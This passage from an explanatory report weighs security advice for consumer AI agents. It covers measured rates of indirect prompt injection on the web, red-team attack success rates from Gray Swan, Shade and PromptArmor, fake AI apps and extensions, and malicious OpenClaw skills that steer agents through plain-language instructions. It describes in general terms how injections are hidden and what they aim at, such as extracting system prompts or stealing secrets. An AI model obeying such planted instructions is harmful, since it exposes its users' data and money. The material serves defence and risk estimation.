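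How much a customer loses also depends on who is liable. Herley points out that US rules limit a bank customer's liability for an unauthorized transfer to $50 if the customer reports it within two days. A purchase is less clearly unauthorized if the customer had given an AI agent permission to buy things.

The formula uses average harm, but someone who couldn't absorb a $1,000 loss might sensibly spend more than its expected value to avoid it, as people do when they buy insurance. Some harms, such as the exposure of medical records, are also hard to price. The formula is still a useful check on warnings that describe only the worst case. If 0.37% of users fall victim to phishing each year, which is Herley's figure, a victim loses about 270 times as much as the average user.

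### Whether people can follow the advice

Most of the people Redmiles and colleagues surveyed thought the advice looked fairly easy to follow, but understanding it was harder. The researchers tested comprehension with Cloze tests, in which readers fill in words missing from a text, and treated scores above 50% as at least partial comprehension. Documents from Google averaged 45%, Apple 42% and Facebook 38%, while those from security companies and general news outlets averaged more than 50%. The people who need a company's help pages may therefore not understand them, even if the pages are accurate.

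In *Am I Just Dumb?*, van Harten, Hernández Gañán and colleagues (2026) watched people try to follow advice rather than judge it on paper. They gave 28 participants in the Netherlands two common pieces of government advice about smart devices: change the default password, and check that the device is up to date. Each participant tried both on three of six bestselling devices, which included a camera, a printer and an Amazon Echo Dot speaker, for a total of 168 sessions, 84 for each piece of advice.

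The password advice concerned simple, publicly known passwords that come with a device. Participants didn't find one in any of the 84 sessions, and the researchers hadn't found one on any of the six devices either. No participant correctly concluded that the advice probably didn't apply, although the researchers had told them at the start that some settings might not apply or be findable. In 50 sessions, the participant found the password for an online account with the manufacturer, and in 49 of those, the participant believed this was the password the advice meant. In 51 of the 84 sessions, the participant finished thinking the task was done.

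Participants did better at updating, but they found out whether the device's own software was current in only 38 of 84 sessions. In another 19, they updated only the phone app that controls the device and believed that this was enough. The smart plug's menu listed the two update options next to each other, and participants ended up at the wrong one in seven of 16 sessions. When participants consulted help pages or searched the web, half of their attempts turned up no way to reach any relevant setting.

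The study was small and its participants were mostly well educated, so it can't give precise failure rates for the public. Most of the devices had English menus, which may have made the tasks harder for Dutch speakers. But people could easily make similar mistakes when following advice on AI. For example, someone might tell an agent in the chat never to send email and believe that this had removed its permission to do so.

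Van Harten and colleagues recommend that campaigners coordinate their advice with device design, or that secure default settings replace the advice. Their results give some support for the second option. In six sessions, the device either started updating itself or reported that it updated automatically. All six ended with the right result, and the participants had no doubt about it.

### The "hacklore" letter

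In November 2025, about 100 current and former security chiefs and practitioners tried to clear away some of the advice that had accumulated. Bob Lord, a former head of security at Yahoo and the Democratic National Committee, led the effort. The signers of *An Open Letter* (2025) call catchy but inaccurate advice "hacklore", and want advisers to stop telling ordinary people to:

- avoid public Wi-Fi
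- never scan QR codes
- never charge devices from public USB ports
- turn off Bluetooth and NFC, the short-range wireless system used for contactless payments
- regularly clear cookies
- regularly change passwords.

They would keep four pieces of advice: install updates, use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), choose strong passphrases and use a password manager. They think good guidance should be "accurate, proportional, and actionable", which largely overlaps with the five questions. They limit their claims to everyday people and small businesses, not people at high risk.

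The signers have a lot of experience but give few figures. They describe large-scale compromises through public Wi-Fi as "exceedingly rare" without estimating how rare. Several also have a commercial interest in the replacements, since the security chiefs of the password-manager companies 1Password and Dashlane both signed. This interest calls for the same caution as Knutsson's affiliate links, though it doesn't make the recommendation wrong.

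Some critics had a different threat in mind. Low Entropy's *The Hacklore Letter and Privacy* accepts four of the six changes, including the one on public Wi-Fi, but argues that the signers have given up on privacy. For example, a restaurant's QR code usually stays in one place, so scanning it reveals where the customer is. If many restaurants use the same ordering company, that company can build a record of where someone eats. The signers could be right that QR codes seldom lead to a hacked account even if the codes also help companies track people, as the blogger argues.

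In The Hacklore Newsletter's *Holiday Travel Hacklore Update* (2026), Lord later replied to similar suggestions by saying that privacy and financial scams are outside the project's current scope. This answers only part of the criticism, because the letter does address privacy when it claims that clearing cookies doesn't stop modern tracking. The Low Entropy blogger thinks that claim is too pessimistic, but still doesn't clear cookies because they don't consider it worth the inconvenience.

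Another objection illustrates Herley's problem. In *The Letter*, a discussion on the Privacy Guides forum, a participant argues that the scarcity of Bluetooth attacks "doesn't mean there couldn't be" any. That is true, but the same could be said for any precaution. The participant's worry that Bluetooth could be used to track devices is more useful because it is about a specific threat that researchers can look for.

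Advice about public Wi-Fi is harder to settle. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Wi-Fi security (ITSP.80.002)* describes fake networks as "common" in places such as coffee shops and airports. In July 2024, The Hacker News reported that an Australian man faced charges of setting up fake Wi-Fi on a domestic flight to steal passwords and data. However, *Public Wi-Fi Security and the Spread of Fear, Uncertainty, and Doubt* (2026) argues that encryption now protects users against nearly all common attacks on a network. That paper also calls for more empirical research, so its argument relies more on how the technology works than on a count of victims.

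An arrest or the word "common" doesn't establish how often people suffer losses, because many people could join a fake network without losing anything. Encryption blocks most eavesdropping, but it can't stop someone from typing a password into a fake login page. Avoiding public Wi-Fi altogether is a small but recurring inconvenience, and on present evidence the blanket advice to do so is overcautious for an ordinary person with an up-to-date phone. Narrower advice, never to enter an email or bank password to join a network, would guard against that kind of password theft with almost no inconvenience.

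The campaign had one early success when, within two weeks, the US Federal Communications Commission took down its page on "juice jacking", the theft of data through public charging ports, according to The Hacklore Newsletter's *Launching the Hacklore Project!* (2025). But on another page, last reviewed the day after the letter came out, the commission still told travellers not to shop or bank on public Wi-Fi and suggested that they test a network's security by deliberately entering the wrong password. Over the holidays, several news outlets repeated an old Transportation Security Administration warning about airport Wi-Fi and charging ports. Herley anticipated this difficulty in 2009, when he compared retiring advice to declassifying documents, because the person who makes the decision bears all of the downside and gets none of the benefit.

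## How often attacks happen and how often they succeed

The break-even formula needs a value for *p*, the yearly chance of a loss. For indirect prompt injection, *p* is roughly the product of four numbers:

p ≈ n × q × s × h

Here *n* is the number of web pages, emails and other outside items an agent reads in a year, *q* is the share of them that contain an injection, *s* is the attack success rate, and *h* is the share of successful attacks that harm the user. Researchers have estimated *q* for the public web by searching a web archive, and *s* by attacking AI models in tests. Estimating *h* requires data on victims.

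### Injections on the public web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino, 2026) searched Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as variations on an order to disregard earlier instructions. The search covered 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the archive for October 2025, and found 27,860 matches, but many came from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. After reviewing the matches, partly by hand, the researchers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages. Adding results from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected machines, brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

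The researchers also worked out the aim of each injection. Some had more than one, so the numbers add up to more than the total.

| Aim | Injections | Typical instruction to the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt it | 8,894 | Output random numbers or endless text |
| Stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | Do not train on this page |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | Include a certain word in the reply |
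| Unclear | 2,632 | Drop the current task and do something else |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 | Give only a positive review |
| Steal information | 13 | Disclose secrets or the developer's standing instructions |

Few of these injections seem designed to harm someone who uses an AI agent. Most target automated programs that copy web pages in bulk, and the website's own operator wrote 78% of them. Comments and other visitor posts, which would let a stranger plant an injection on a site the user trusts, accounted for only 1.4%. Of the 13 attempts to steal information, nine targeted the AI system's standing instructions and four targeted other secrets. The researchers counted another 157 injections as disruption, such as commands to delete a database.

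About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that browsers never display, such as code comments and the headers a server sends with the page. Others used tiny type or text the same colour as the background, so 87% were hidden in total. A user who looks over a page before sending an agent there would miss most of them.

Google published the results of a similar search of Common Crawl in April 2026. Its team searched for known injection phrases, used Gemini to judge whether each suspicious passage belonged on its page, and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and attempts to keep AI agents off websites, including one that sent agents to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections were meant to steal data or delete the user's files, but these were mostly crude and looked like experiments or pranks by individual website owners.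 The team saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

Google also repeated the search on several editions of the archive and found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It expects attacks to keep growing in number and sophistication. A 32% rise every three months would triple the number in a year, but three months is a short period from which to project a trend. Khodayari and colleagues point out that Google gave no estimate of how common injections are, so the rise could have started from a very low level.

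Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint found the same injection templates on several websites and concluded that they probably came from organized tools. Like Google, Forcepoint found no sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Shared templates are weak evidence of organized crime, because site owners also copy from one another. In the data from Khodayari and colleagues, 54 templates accounted for 95% of all injections, and the most common one is only a request for random numbers.

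### What an agent would meet in a year

The Common Crawl results give a rough value for *q*. With 9,676 affected pages in 1.2 billion, about one page in 124,000 contains an injection. An agent that reads 50 random pages a day reads 18,250 a year, so it would encounter an injection about 0.15 times a year, or about once every seven years.

Khodayari and colleagues tested how often models obeyed 100 of the injections by asking 13 models to summarize the pages that contained them. They presented each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. Small models obeyed 8% of the time when given only the page's plain text. When the page kept its structure, the average for all models was between 0.2% and 1.1%, depending on the format. The structure probably helps because it shows the model that a passage comes from a hidden part of the page. But some of the improvement came from failed runs, because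 the two longest formats were too much for some models and caused errors in 20% and 26% of runs.

If it obeyed 8% of injections, the agent would obey one about 0.012 times a year, or once in 85 years. The closed-source models in the test, such as OpenAI's GPT models, obeyed in 5 of 800 runs. At that rate, the agent would obey an injection about 0.001 times a year.

Even 0.012 overstates the danger from these pages, because most of the instructions would only spoil a summary. The researchers found attempts to steal information on ten pages. If all ten were in Common Crawl, the agent would encounter one about every 6,600 years. A million people using such agents would have about 150 encounters a year in total, and if 8% of those attacks succeeded, there would be about 12 successful attacks a year.

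In the made-up example of approving an agent's payments, the precaution was worthwhile if the yearly chance of a $1,000 loss exceeded 1.7%. Random web pages wouldn't reach that threshold, even if every injection the agent obeyed cost its user $1,000. However, there are several reasons not to treat this as an estimate of the total risk:

- Common Crawl leaves out email, most social media and anything else behind a login, which is where a personal agent does much of its work.
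- The search could find only the phrases it was looking for. It would miss unusual wording, most other languages, text inside images, and sites that show an injection only to AI agents. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound. If they found only one injection in a hundred, the agent would meet about 15 a year.
- Nobody browses at random. Injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites, but shopping and job-listing sites had raised rates even among popular ones.
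- The models only had to summarize a page. An agent with tools might obey more or less often, and could do more damage if it did.
- The archive dates from October 2025, before the release of OpenClaw, Muse or Dots. Criminals have more reason to write injections now that more people have agents worth attacking.

Email matters most, because an attacker can choose who receives it. Suppose an agent reads one malicious email a month, or 12 injections a year, about 80 times as many as in the web calculation. The chance that at least one succeeds within a year is 1.2% if each has a 0.1% chance of success, and 72% if each has a 10% chance. The rate of one email a month is invented, and we can't learn the real rate from a search of public web pages.

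### How often attacks succeed in tests

Both 0.1% and 10% are within the range of recent test results. In September 2026, Anthropic published detailed figures in the system card (a report on how a developer tested a model) for Claude Fable 5.1, the version before Fable 5.2.

One of the tests came from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public prompt injection competitions. It collected 1,804 attacks that had worked well against several models and tried them in 37 scenarios. An attack succeeded if it led to a serious result, such as leaking private data or making an unintended payment. A single attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker who made 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of at least one success. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 0.4% and 4.8%. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant model from another company, with a 9.2% success rate for attackers after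 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

Attackers are much more likely to succeed if they can try repeatedly. In an earlier Gray Swan test, described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% after ten attempts and 63% after 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, those rates would have been 38% and 99%. The actual rates were lower, probably because some scenarios were much harder to attack than others, and repeated attempts at those added little.

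An attacker who sends a consumer a single email may already have tried many versions of it, because he can practise on his own subscription to the same product until something works. He can then send that version to thousands of people, and if it fools one person's agent, it may well fool the others. Anthropic argues that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. The first point is stronger for a company's custom-built agent than for an app that anyone can download, but the second applies to both. A provider that notices an attack can also protect all its users at once.

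The attacker's skill matters even more than the number of attempts. Gray Swan also makes Shade, an automated attacker that learns from earlier attempts. In tests on 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each, one version of Shade succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts against Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained another version for longer and on more varied attacks, and it succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against the same model in the same scenarios. Both versions had trained on the scenarios used in the test, an advantage that real attackers rarely have. Anthropic regards the second result as a stress test rather than a forecast.

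#### Safeguards around the model

The software around a model can reduce the attack success rate considerably. When Anthropic added detectors that look for injected instructions in what the model reads, the stronger Shade's success rate against Opus 5 fell from 90.93% to 18.21%. Older Anthropic results show that the quality of these safeguards also matters. In a browser test that gave the attacker 100 attempts per scenario, 13.8% of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded without safeguards. Anthropic's original safeguards reduced this only to 10.7%, but improved ones reduced it to 2.0%.

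Of the newer tests, the one on browser use is probably the most relevant to consumers. Anthropic gave attackers ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios. Without safeguards, 2.64% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. None succeeded with "auto mode", which combines the detectors with a program that blocks dangerous actions.

No attack succeeded in the 110 scenarios, which is a good result, but by a standard statistical rule of thumb, the true success rate in similar scenarios could still be as high as about 3%. Anthropic had also developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so new attacks designed specifically for Fable 5.1 and its safeguards might succeed more often.

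Users may not be able to tell from a product's name which model is protecting them. Fable 5.1 passes some requests to older models when a filter detects a possible cybersecurity or biology risk. Of the 29 browser attacks that succeeded without safeguards, 21 came after such a switch. In the coding test with the stronger Shade, all the successful attacks were against the older model, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

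#### Results from outside the laboratories

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a test by a security company, includes several newer models. It uses long workplace tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and gives the attacker five attempts. The results for some of the models were:

| Model | Attack success rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
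| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The exact order of the top models is uncertain because the margins of error of neighbouring models overlap, but the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be chance. Some newer versions also did much better than older ones. Grok's rate fell from 91.4% in version 4.5 to 33.3% in version 4.7, and GPT-6 Astra's rate was 7.6%, compared with 33.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

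OpenAI launched Dots on GPT-6 Astra, but the 7.6% figure doesn't measure the risk of using a Dot, because PromptArmor tested workplace tasks rather than household ones, and a Dot's own checks and permission settings may stop some attacks that succeed against the model. PromptArmor also has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, and advertises that its attacks succeed more often against leading models than the attacks used in other tests. Anthropic has an interest in showing few weaknesses when it reports on its own models.

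Other developers have published less than Anthropic. When VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents in mid-2026, Anthropic had tested four kinds of agent use, OpenAI had published a single score for known attacks through connected services, and Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI more recently reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections. That implies a failure rate of 2.87%, but the figure means little unless we know how strong the attacks were and how many attempts the attacker had.

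### Why the rates can't be compared

The results for Claude Opus 5 show how much an attack success rate depends on the test:

| Test of Opus 5 | What the attacker had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Browser use, with auto mode | Ten attempts per scenario, attacks developed against an older model | 0% of attempts |
| Browser use, without safeguards | The same | 2.09% of attempts |
| Gray Swan's collected attacks | One attempt | 0.4% |
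| Gray Swan's collected attacks | 15 attempts | 4.8% chance of at least one success |
| FrontierBreach | Five attempts at workplace tasks | 10.0% |
| Coding, first version of Shade | 200 attempts per scenario | 2.68% of attempts, at least one success in 27 of 40 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger version of Shade | The same | 90.93% of attempts, at least one success in all 40 scenarios |

This table includes attack success rates of 0% and 91%, so an advertiser and a critic could each truthfully cite a number that suits them. A single test can also produce two very different numbers, depending on whether it counts attempts or scenarios. The first version of Shade failed in more than 97% of its attempts but succeeded at least once in two-thirds of the scenarios.

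Tests with the same name may also differ. The Decoder reported that when Opus 5 came out, it had a 2.0% attack success rate after 15 attempts in Gray Swan's test. Anthropic's September system card gives 4.8% for the same model and number of attempts, because Gray Swan had since added scenarios and attacks. A reader who didn't know this might conclude that the model had become less safe.

A fair comparison of success rates needs the same attacks, tasks, safeguards and number of attempts. Within a single test, the rates can help a consumer choose between models or decide whether to turn on a safeguard. Multiplying them by the one-in-124,000 figure for web pages wouldn't give a consumer's personal risk, because the tests use attacks selected for their strength, while most attacks on the web are crude.

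### Demonstrations, attempts and losses

News about prompt injection often mixes evidence of what attackers can do, what they have tried and what they have achieved. The differences matter for estimating *p*:

- A *demonstration* shows that an attack works on a test account or in a laboratory. Examples are the office email that fooled ChatGPT in half of the tests, and EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could leak data without the user doing anything, as Cross describes.
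- An *attempt* is an injection that somebody has placed where real agents may read it. Khodayari and colleagues and Google found many of these, though most were harmless.
- A *loss* has a victim whose money, data or account suffered because an agent obeyed the injected text.

The searches and tests described here don't measure losses. Agents may never have read a page found in an archive, or every agent that read it may have ignored the instruction. The searches and tests provide rough values for *q* and *s* in the formula, but none for *h*.

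Cross quotes an IBM estimate that the average breach caused by prompt injection costs $5.89 million. IBM's breach research covers organizations, so the figure doesn't indicate what a household might lose. It also doesn't indicate how many breaches occur.

Mishaps without an attacker, such as the one with the gym's waiting list, don't belong in a count of prompt injection losses either.

Reported losses from prompt injection could be well below the real number. Confirming a loss would require the text that the agent read and a record of what it did next, and victims may have neither. If an agent forwards private email to a stranger, the message comes from the user's own account and may not raise suspicion. A bank that investigates a strange purchase may see only that the customer's agent made it.

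The companies that run the agents can better measure the risk. Anthropic, for example, already uses detectors in many of its products to flag suspected injections in the material Claude reads. If providers published how many confirmed injections they find per million tasks, and how many of those lead to a harmful action, consumers would have a base rate that covers email and logged-in sites.

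## Choosing and installing an AI tool

Malware that poses as an AI tool is better documented than losses from prompt injection. Researchers can count downloads, infected computers and stolen logins, so they can check much of the advice on installing AI tools against real cases.

### Fake apps and installers

*Fake ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini apps now used as bait for malware attacks* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the antivirus company Kaspersky had found 92,000 attacks disguised as AI services in 2026 by late August. Most imitated ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. These attacks are clearly happening outside the laboratory, though the figure doesn't measure how many people lost something to them.

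The usual advice is to choose a reputable tool and get it from the official source. Following it would have protected users from fake installers such as the malicious Claude setup file that the security company Sophos examined. Sophos's researchers call installing only from the maker's confirmed web address "the earliest and best defense", according to Help Net Security's *Attackers impersonate popular AI brands to spread malware*. The advice is well supported as a defense against fake installers, and checking the address takes only a few seconds.

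A well-known website can host software from unofficial sources. *Fake ChatGPT and Claude GitHub Downloads Spread Yoba Malware* (Ticong, 2026) describes how criminals spread malware in October 2026 through fake ChatGPT and Claude downloads on GitHub, where anyone can publish software. The files carried digital signatures, which identify the certificate holder and reveal later tampering but don't show that a program is safe.

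Even pages on an AI company's own website can be unsafe, because strangers can publish there too. *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a custom chatbot that attackers built on ChatGPT and called "Plus 5.6", which sounded like a new OpenAI model. The chatbot was on the real ChatGPT website, but it sent visitors to a fake security check that tricked them into running a harmful Windows command. The resulting malware could access their files, screen, webcam and microphone. TechRadar's *Experts warn this fake Claude install guide* describes a similar trick from August 2026. Attackers bought a Google ad for a fake installation guide to Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, and the guide had a genuine claude.ai link.

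Checking the web address would have revealed nothing wrong in either case, so "use the official site" is incomplete advice. A useful addition is a warning never to paste a command into the computer because a web page asks for it. Ordinary chatbot apps don't require this. Some programmers' tools do install that way, which made the Claude Code guide more believable. Users of those tools need to start from the maker's own documentation instead of a search ad or a shared chat.

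On phones, the advice is to install apps from Apple's App Store or Google Play. EMARKETER's *Sora copycats expose a growing App Store scam economy* reported that after OpenAI launched its Sora video app in autumn 2025, more than a dozen impostors appeared in the App Store and collected nearly 300,000 installs and over $160,000 before Apple acted. BGR's *Beware Of Sora 2 App Clones Out In The Wild* reported that one reached ninth place in the App Store's photo and video chart and that Google Play had clones too. Using an official store or relying on an app's chart position did not protect these users, although the App Store impostors collected only about 53 cents per install.

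Popular guides from Fox News and Malwarebytes (*Attack of the clones*) recommend official stores but also tell readers to check the developer's name, which for ChatGPT should be OpenAI. Together, the two tips are well supported. Checking the name would have exposed the Sora impostors unless they had also faked it.

### Browser extensions and "Featured" badges

A browser extension with permission to read every page can read both sides of a chatbot conversation. In December 2025, Koi Security, a company that sells tools for detecting harmful extensions, reported that the free extension Urban VPN Proxy was copying its users' conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and several other chatbots. The extension's publisher shared the data with an affiliated data broker. The copying began with an automatic update on 9 July 2025 and continued even when the VPN was off, and users could stop it only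 by removing the extension. Koi found the same code in the publisher's other extensions, which together with Urban VPN Proxy had more than 8 million users.

Urban VPN looked trustworthy by the usual signs. It had 4.7 stars from 58,000 reviews and a "Featured" badge, which Google says it gives only after its staff have reviewed an extension. Seven of the publisher's eight listings in the Chrome and Edge stores had such a badge. Either Google's reviewers missed the code or it was added after their review.

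OX Security's *900K Users Compromised* describes another case from the same month. Two extensions that copied a legitimate AI sidebar sent attackers their users' ChatGPT and DeepSeek conversations and the addresses of all their open tabs every 30 minutes. Together they had over 900,000 downloads, and the more popular one had the store's Featured badge. Both were still in the store the day after OX Security reported them to Google, but SecurityWeek's *Chrome Extensions With 900,000 Downloads Caught Stealing AI Chats* later reported that they were gone.

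These cases show that a badge can be badly wrong, but not how often. Featured extensions may be safer on average, but nobody seems to have compared the share of malicious ones among extensions with and without the badge. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher, 2025) gives a rough figure for AI extensions in general. Of 5,551 extensions with AI-related names or descriptions that had appeared in the Chrome Web Store between January and mid-September 2025, 154 were malicious and previously unreported, or about one in 36. This counts extensions rather than users, so it isn't the chance that a typical user has a malicious one.

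Singapore's July advisory suggests two further checks, but these cases would have defeated both of them for many users:

- *Look for excessive permissions.* An AI sidebar that works on any website needs permission to read any website. The malicious copies asked for access that matched their apparent purpose.
- *Read the privacy policy.* Urban VPN's policy did disclose the collection of chatbot conversations, but people who had installed it before July 2025 would have had to read the policy again after an update they probably didn't notice. One of the fake sidebars had a policy that simply lied, claiming not to collect personal information.

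Honest developers may not disclose much either. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) cites an audit of third-party services that custom versions of ChatGPT could use. Only 5.8% of those services disclosed their data collection in a privacy policy.

Having fewer extensions would have helped more. The fake sidebars offered access to chatbots that people could have opened in an ordinary tab, so skipping them would have meant losing only a little convenience. Removing unused extensions also limits the damage from a later update. Turning off updates for the browser itself makes less sense, because they repair security flaws.

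### Skills for OpenClaw

OpenClaw users can download skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace. Koi Security checked all 2,857 skills there in early February 2026 and found 341 malicious ones, about one in eight, according to The Hacker News (2026). Of these, 335 belonged to a single campaign that used fake installation requirements to put a password stealer on Macs. By 16 February, Koi's count had risen to 824.

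ClawHub responded by adding automated scanners, including VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of many antivirus programs. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, then looked for malicious skills that the scanners had missed. Between February and May 2026, it found five that were still available. Two installed password stealers, and one of these had passed ClawHub's automated audit. Another hid its malware in a file with 22 megabytes of filler, because many scanners skip very large files.

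The remaining two skills needed no malware. One posed as a financial adviser and made the agent recommend products through links that earned its author a commission. The other had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet so he could buy a new token cheaply before anyone else. Both relied on plain-language instructions to the agent, which are hard for malware scanners to recognize.

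Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, measured how well the scanners worked. Two people with software security experience reviewed 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results and identified those that raised a concern serious enough for a human to investigate. Of those skills, VirusTotal had flagged about 25%, a scanner that checks code against fixed rules had flagged 22%, and one based on a language model had flagged 61%.

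A clean scan result is weak evidence that a skill is safe. These rates imply that about 39% of all skills in the sampled group were of concern, compared with 24% of those that all three scanners had passed and about 36% of those with only a VirusTotal pass. But "of concern" is much broader than "malicious", and the group contained only 276 of more than 65,000 skills.

VirusTotal does better on actual malware. In *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), a dataset of 67,453 skills, it flagged 150 of the 206 that ClawHub ultimately judged malicious. Some of that agreement may be circular if ClawHub relied on VirusTotal's results. False alarms are also common. ClawHub's own scanner labelled up to 42% of skills suspicious in the data for *Context Matters* (2026), which concludes that many of those labels are probably wrong. Users who see warnings this often have little reason to take them seriously.

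Advice to install only trusted skills is therefore incomplete unless it explains how to recognize one. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026) lists criteria for trust, such as source code that anyone can inspect, a known publisher and recent maintenance. It also recommends checking how a skill's code handles files, passwords and network access, which most people can't do. They usually can't rely on other users' feedback either, since 78% of the skills Xiong and Zhang counted had no stars and no comments. For someone who can't read code, the simplest safe rule is to avoid third-party skills.

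### Stolen chatbot logins

In 2025, infostealers exposed more than 300,000 ChatGPT logins, according to IBM (2026). The password stealers on ClawHub are infostealers, but this type of malware also spreads through software unrelated to AI. When a seller on a criminal forum advertised a large batch of OpenAI logins, the security company KELA traced his samples to infostealers on users' own devices and found no breach at OpenAI, as CyberInsider reported.

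IT Brew compared IBM's count of exposed logins with ChatGPT's reported 800 million weekly users. That gives about one exposed login per 2,700 users a year, or 0.04%, a tenth of Herley's old estimate for phishing. The true rate could be higher, because IBM saw only logins that criminals offered for sale, or lower, because such collections often contain old or duplicate entries.

Advisers recommend a strong, unique password and a second login factor, such as a code from an app. Both help against a thief who guesses a password, takes it from another site's breach or buys it in a list. But after a login, the website gives the browser a token, a small piece of data that keeps the user signed in. A thief who steals a live session by copying this token to his own browser may be able to use the account without a password, second factor or passkey.

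Okta, which sells login security, searched a collection of data stolen by infostealer malware that criminals had given away on 2 August 2026. The malware had taken Google login tokens from 4,144 of the 5,871 infected computers in the collection, and 94% of all the Google tokens had not yet expired. Google uses the same login for Gemini as for Gmail, so these tokens potentially opened both. Of the 561 Anthropic tokens, 164 were unexpired. Okta didn't try to use the tokens, and the providers may already have cancelled some. One victim had downloaded an infected copy of a computer game.

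Once a stolen session expires, the thief has to log in again, and the second factor can stop him. The advice to use a second factor is well supported for password theft but incomplete for infostealers, which people can better avoid by being careful about what they install. SOCRadar points out that changing the password doesn't solve the problem while the malware is still on the computer, because the malware will copy the new password too.

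The value of a second factor depends on what someone can access through the account. If a stolen login costs its owner $100, the average loss at IBM's rate is about 4 cents per user per year, less than the value of the minutes spent setting up the protection. If it costs $10,000, which is conceivable for an agent with access to a mailbox and a payment card, the average loss is $3.75 a year. These estimates cover only the logins IBM saw and leave out any harm from exposed conversations. The case for a second factor is strongest for the email or Google account that someone uses to sign in to other services.

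A technical fix called device-bound sessions ties a token to the computer that received it, so a copy doesn't work on another computer. Chrome has supported this on Windows since version 145, released in March 2026, but websites must also adopt it. Users only need to keep the browser up to date.

### What antivirus software and VPNs can see

Antivirus software can stop many fake installers because it examines files and watches what programs do on the device. In the impersonation cases Sophos reviewed, the protections that worked were conventional ones, based on how the malware arrived and behaved rather than on anything specific to AI. Sophos sells such protection, but its finding is plausible because an infostealer is the same program whether it is disguised as Claude or as a game. Windows and macOS already include malware protection, and this evidence doesn't show how much a paid product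 adds.

Antivirus software is poorly suited to catching prompt injection. If an email tricks an agent into forwarding bank statements, the agent uses a valid login and the normal mail service, so there is no malicious file to find and the traffic is ordinary. With Muse or a Dot, the agent runs on a computer in the company's cloud, so antivirus software on the user's laptop can't observe it.

Knutsson nevertheless includes "strong antivirus software" among his steps for using AI browsers, saying it can detect suspicious scripts, unauthorized system changes and malicious network activity even if an attack starts in the browser. But his article opens by saying that criminals don't always need malware any more, and this step fails when they don't use it. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser*, a story on prompt injection, also includes a guide to the best antivirus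 products. These could help against one attack the story mentions, in which hidden text makes the browser download and run a malicious add-on. However, antivirus software is unsupported as protection against an agent that misuses the access it already has.

Research evidence doesn't support using a VPN as protection against prompt injection, fake AI tools or stolen sessions. A VPN encrypts the connection between the user's device and the VPN company, and hides the user's network address from the websites they visit. Chatbot sites already encrypt their traffic, so on a public network a VPN mainly hides which sites someone is using. It doesn't check web pages for hidden instructions, and an agent that works in the cloud doesn't use the device's connection.

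Installing a privacy tool can expose the conversations it is supposed to protect. Urban VPN's browser extension advertised "AI protection" that would warn users before they shared personal details with a chatbot, while also copying the entire conversation. An ordinary VPN can't read an encrypted chat, but the extension's code ran inside the chatbot's page, where the text is readable.

### Following Singapore's OpenClaw advice at home

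Singapore's warnings about OpenClaw are based on the software's vulnerabilities and permissive default settings, as well as the malicious skills. By late April 2026, researchers had catalogued over 400 vulnerabilities, including more than 100 of high severity and more than 10 critical, according to IMDA. Unless the user restricts it, OpenClaw can open any file available to the account that installed it.

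The news site People Matters called IMDA's case study a "strong warning". The document itself concludes that the aim is "not to avoid" autonomous agents but to use them with clear limits. Much of it is beyond a household, such as routing the agent's traffic through a filtering server. The shorter list that the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore wrote for individuals is more realistic:

| Advice for individuals | What a home user can do | What it leaves open |
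|---|---|---|
| Keep OpenClaw off devices with sensitive data | Use a spare computer or rent one in the cloud | Accounts connected to the agent |
| Run it without administrator rights | Create a new, empty user account for it | Flaws that let an attacker take over the whole computer |
| Keep passwords and financial records out of its reach | Don't sign in to personal accounts on that machine | Anything the agent needs for its work |
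| Install only skills from verifiable sources | Do without third-party skills | Instructions hidden in emails and web pages |
| Require approval for serious actions | Use settings that block the action, not just an instruction in the chat | Mistakes the user approves |
| Update promptly and replace login keys | Check for updates often, since OpenClaw had over 100 in its first six months | Flaws nobody has repaired yet |

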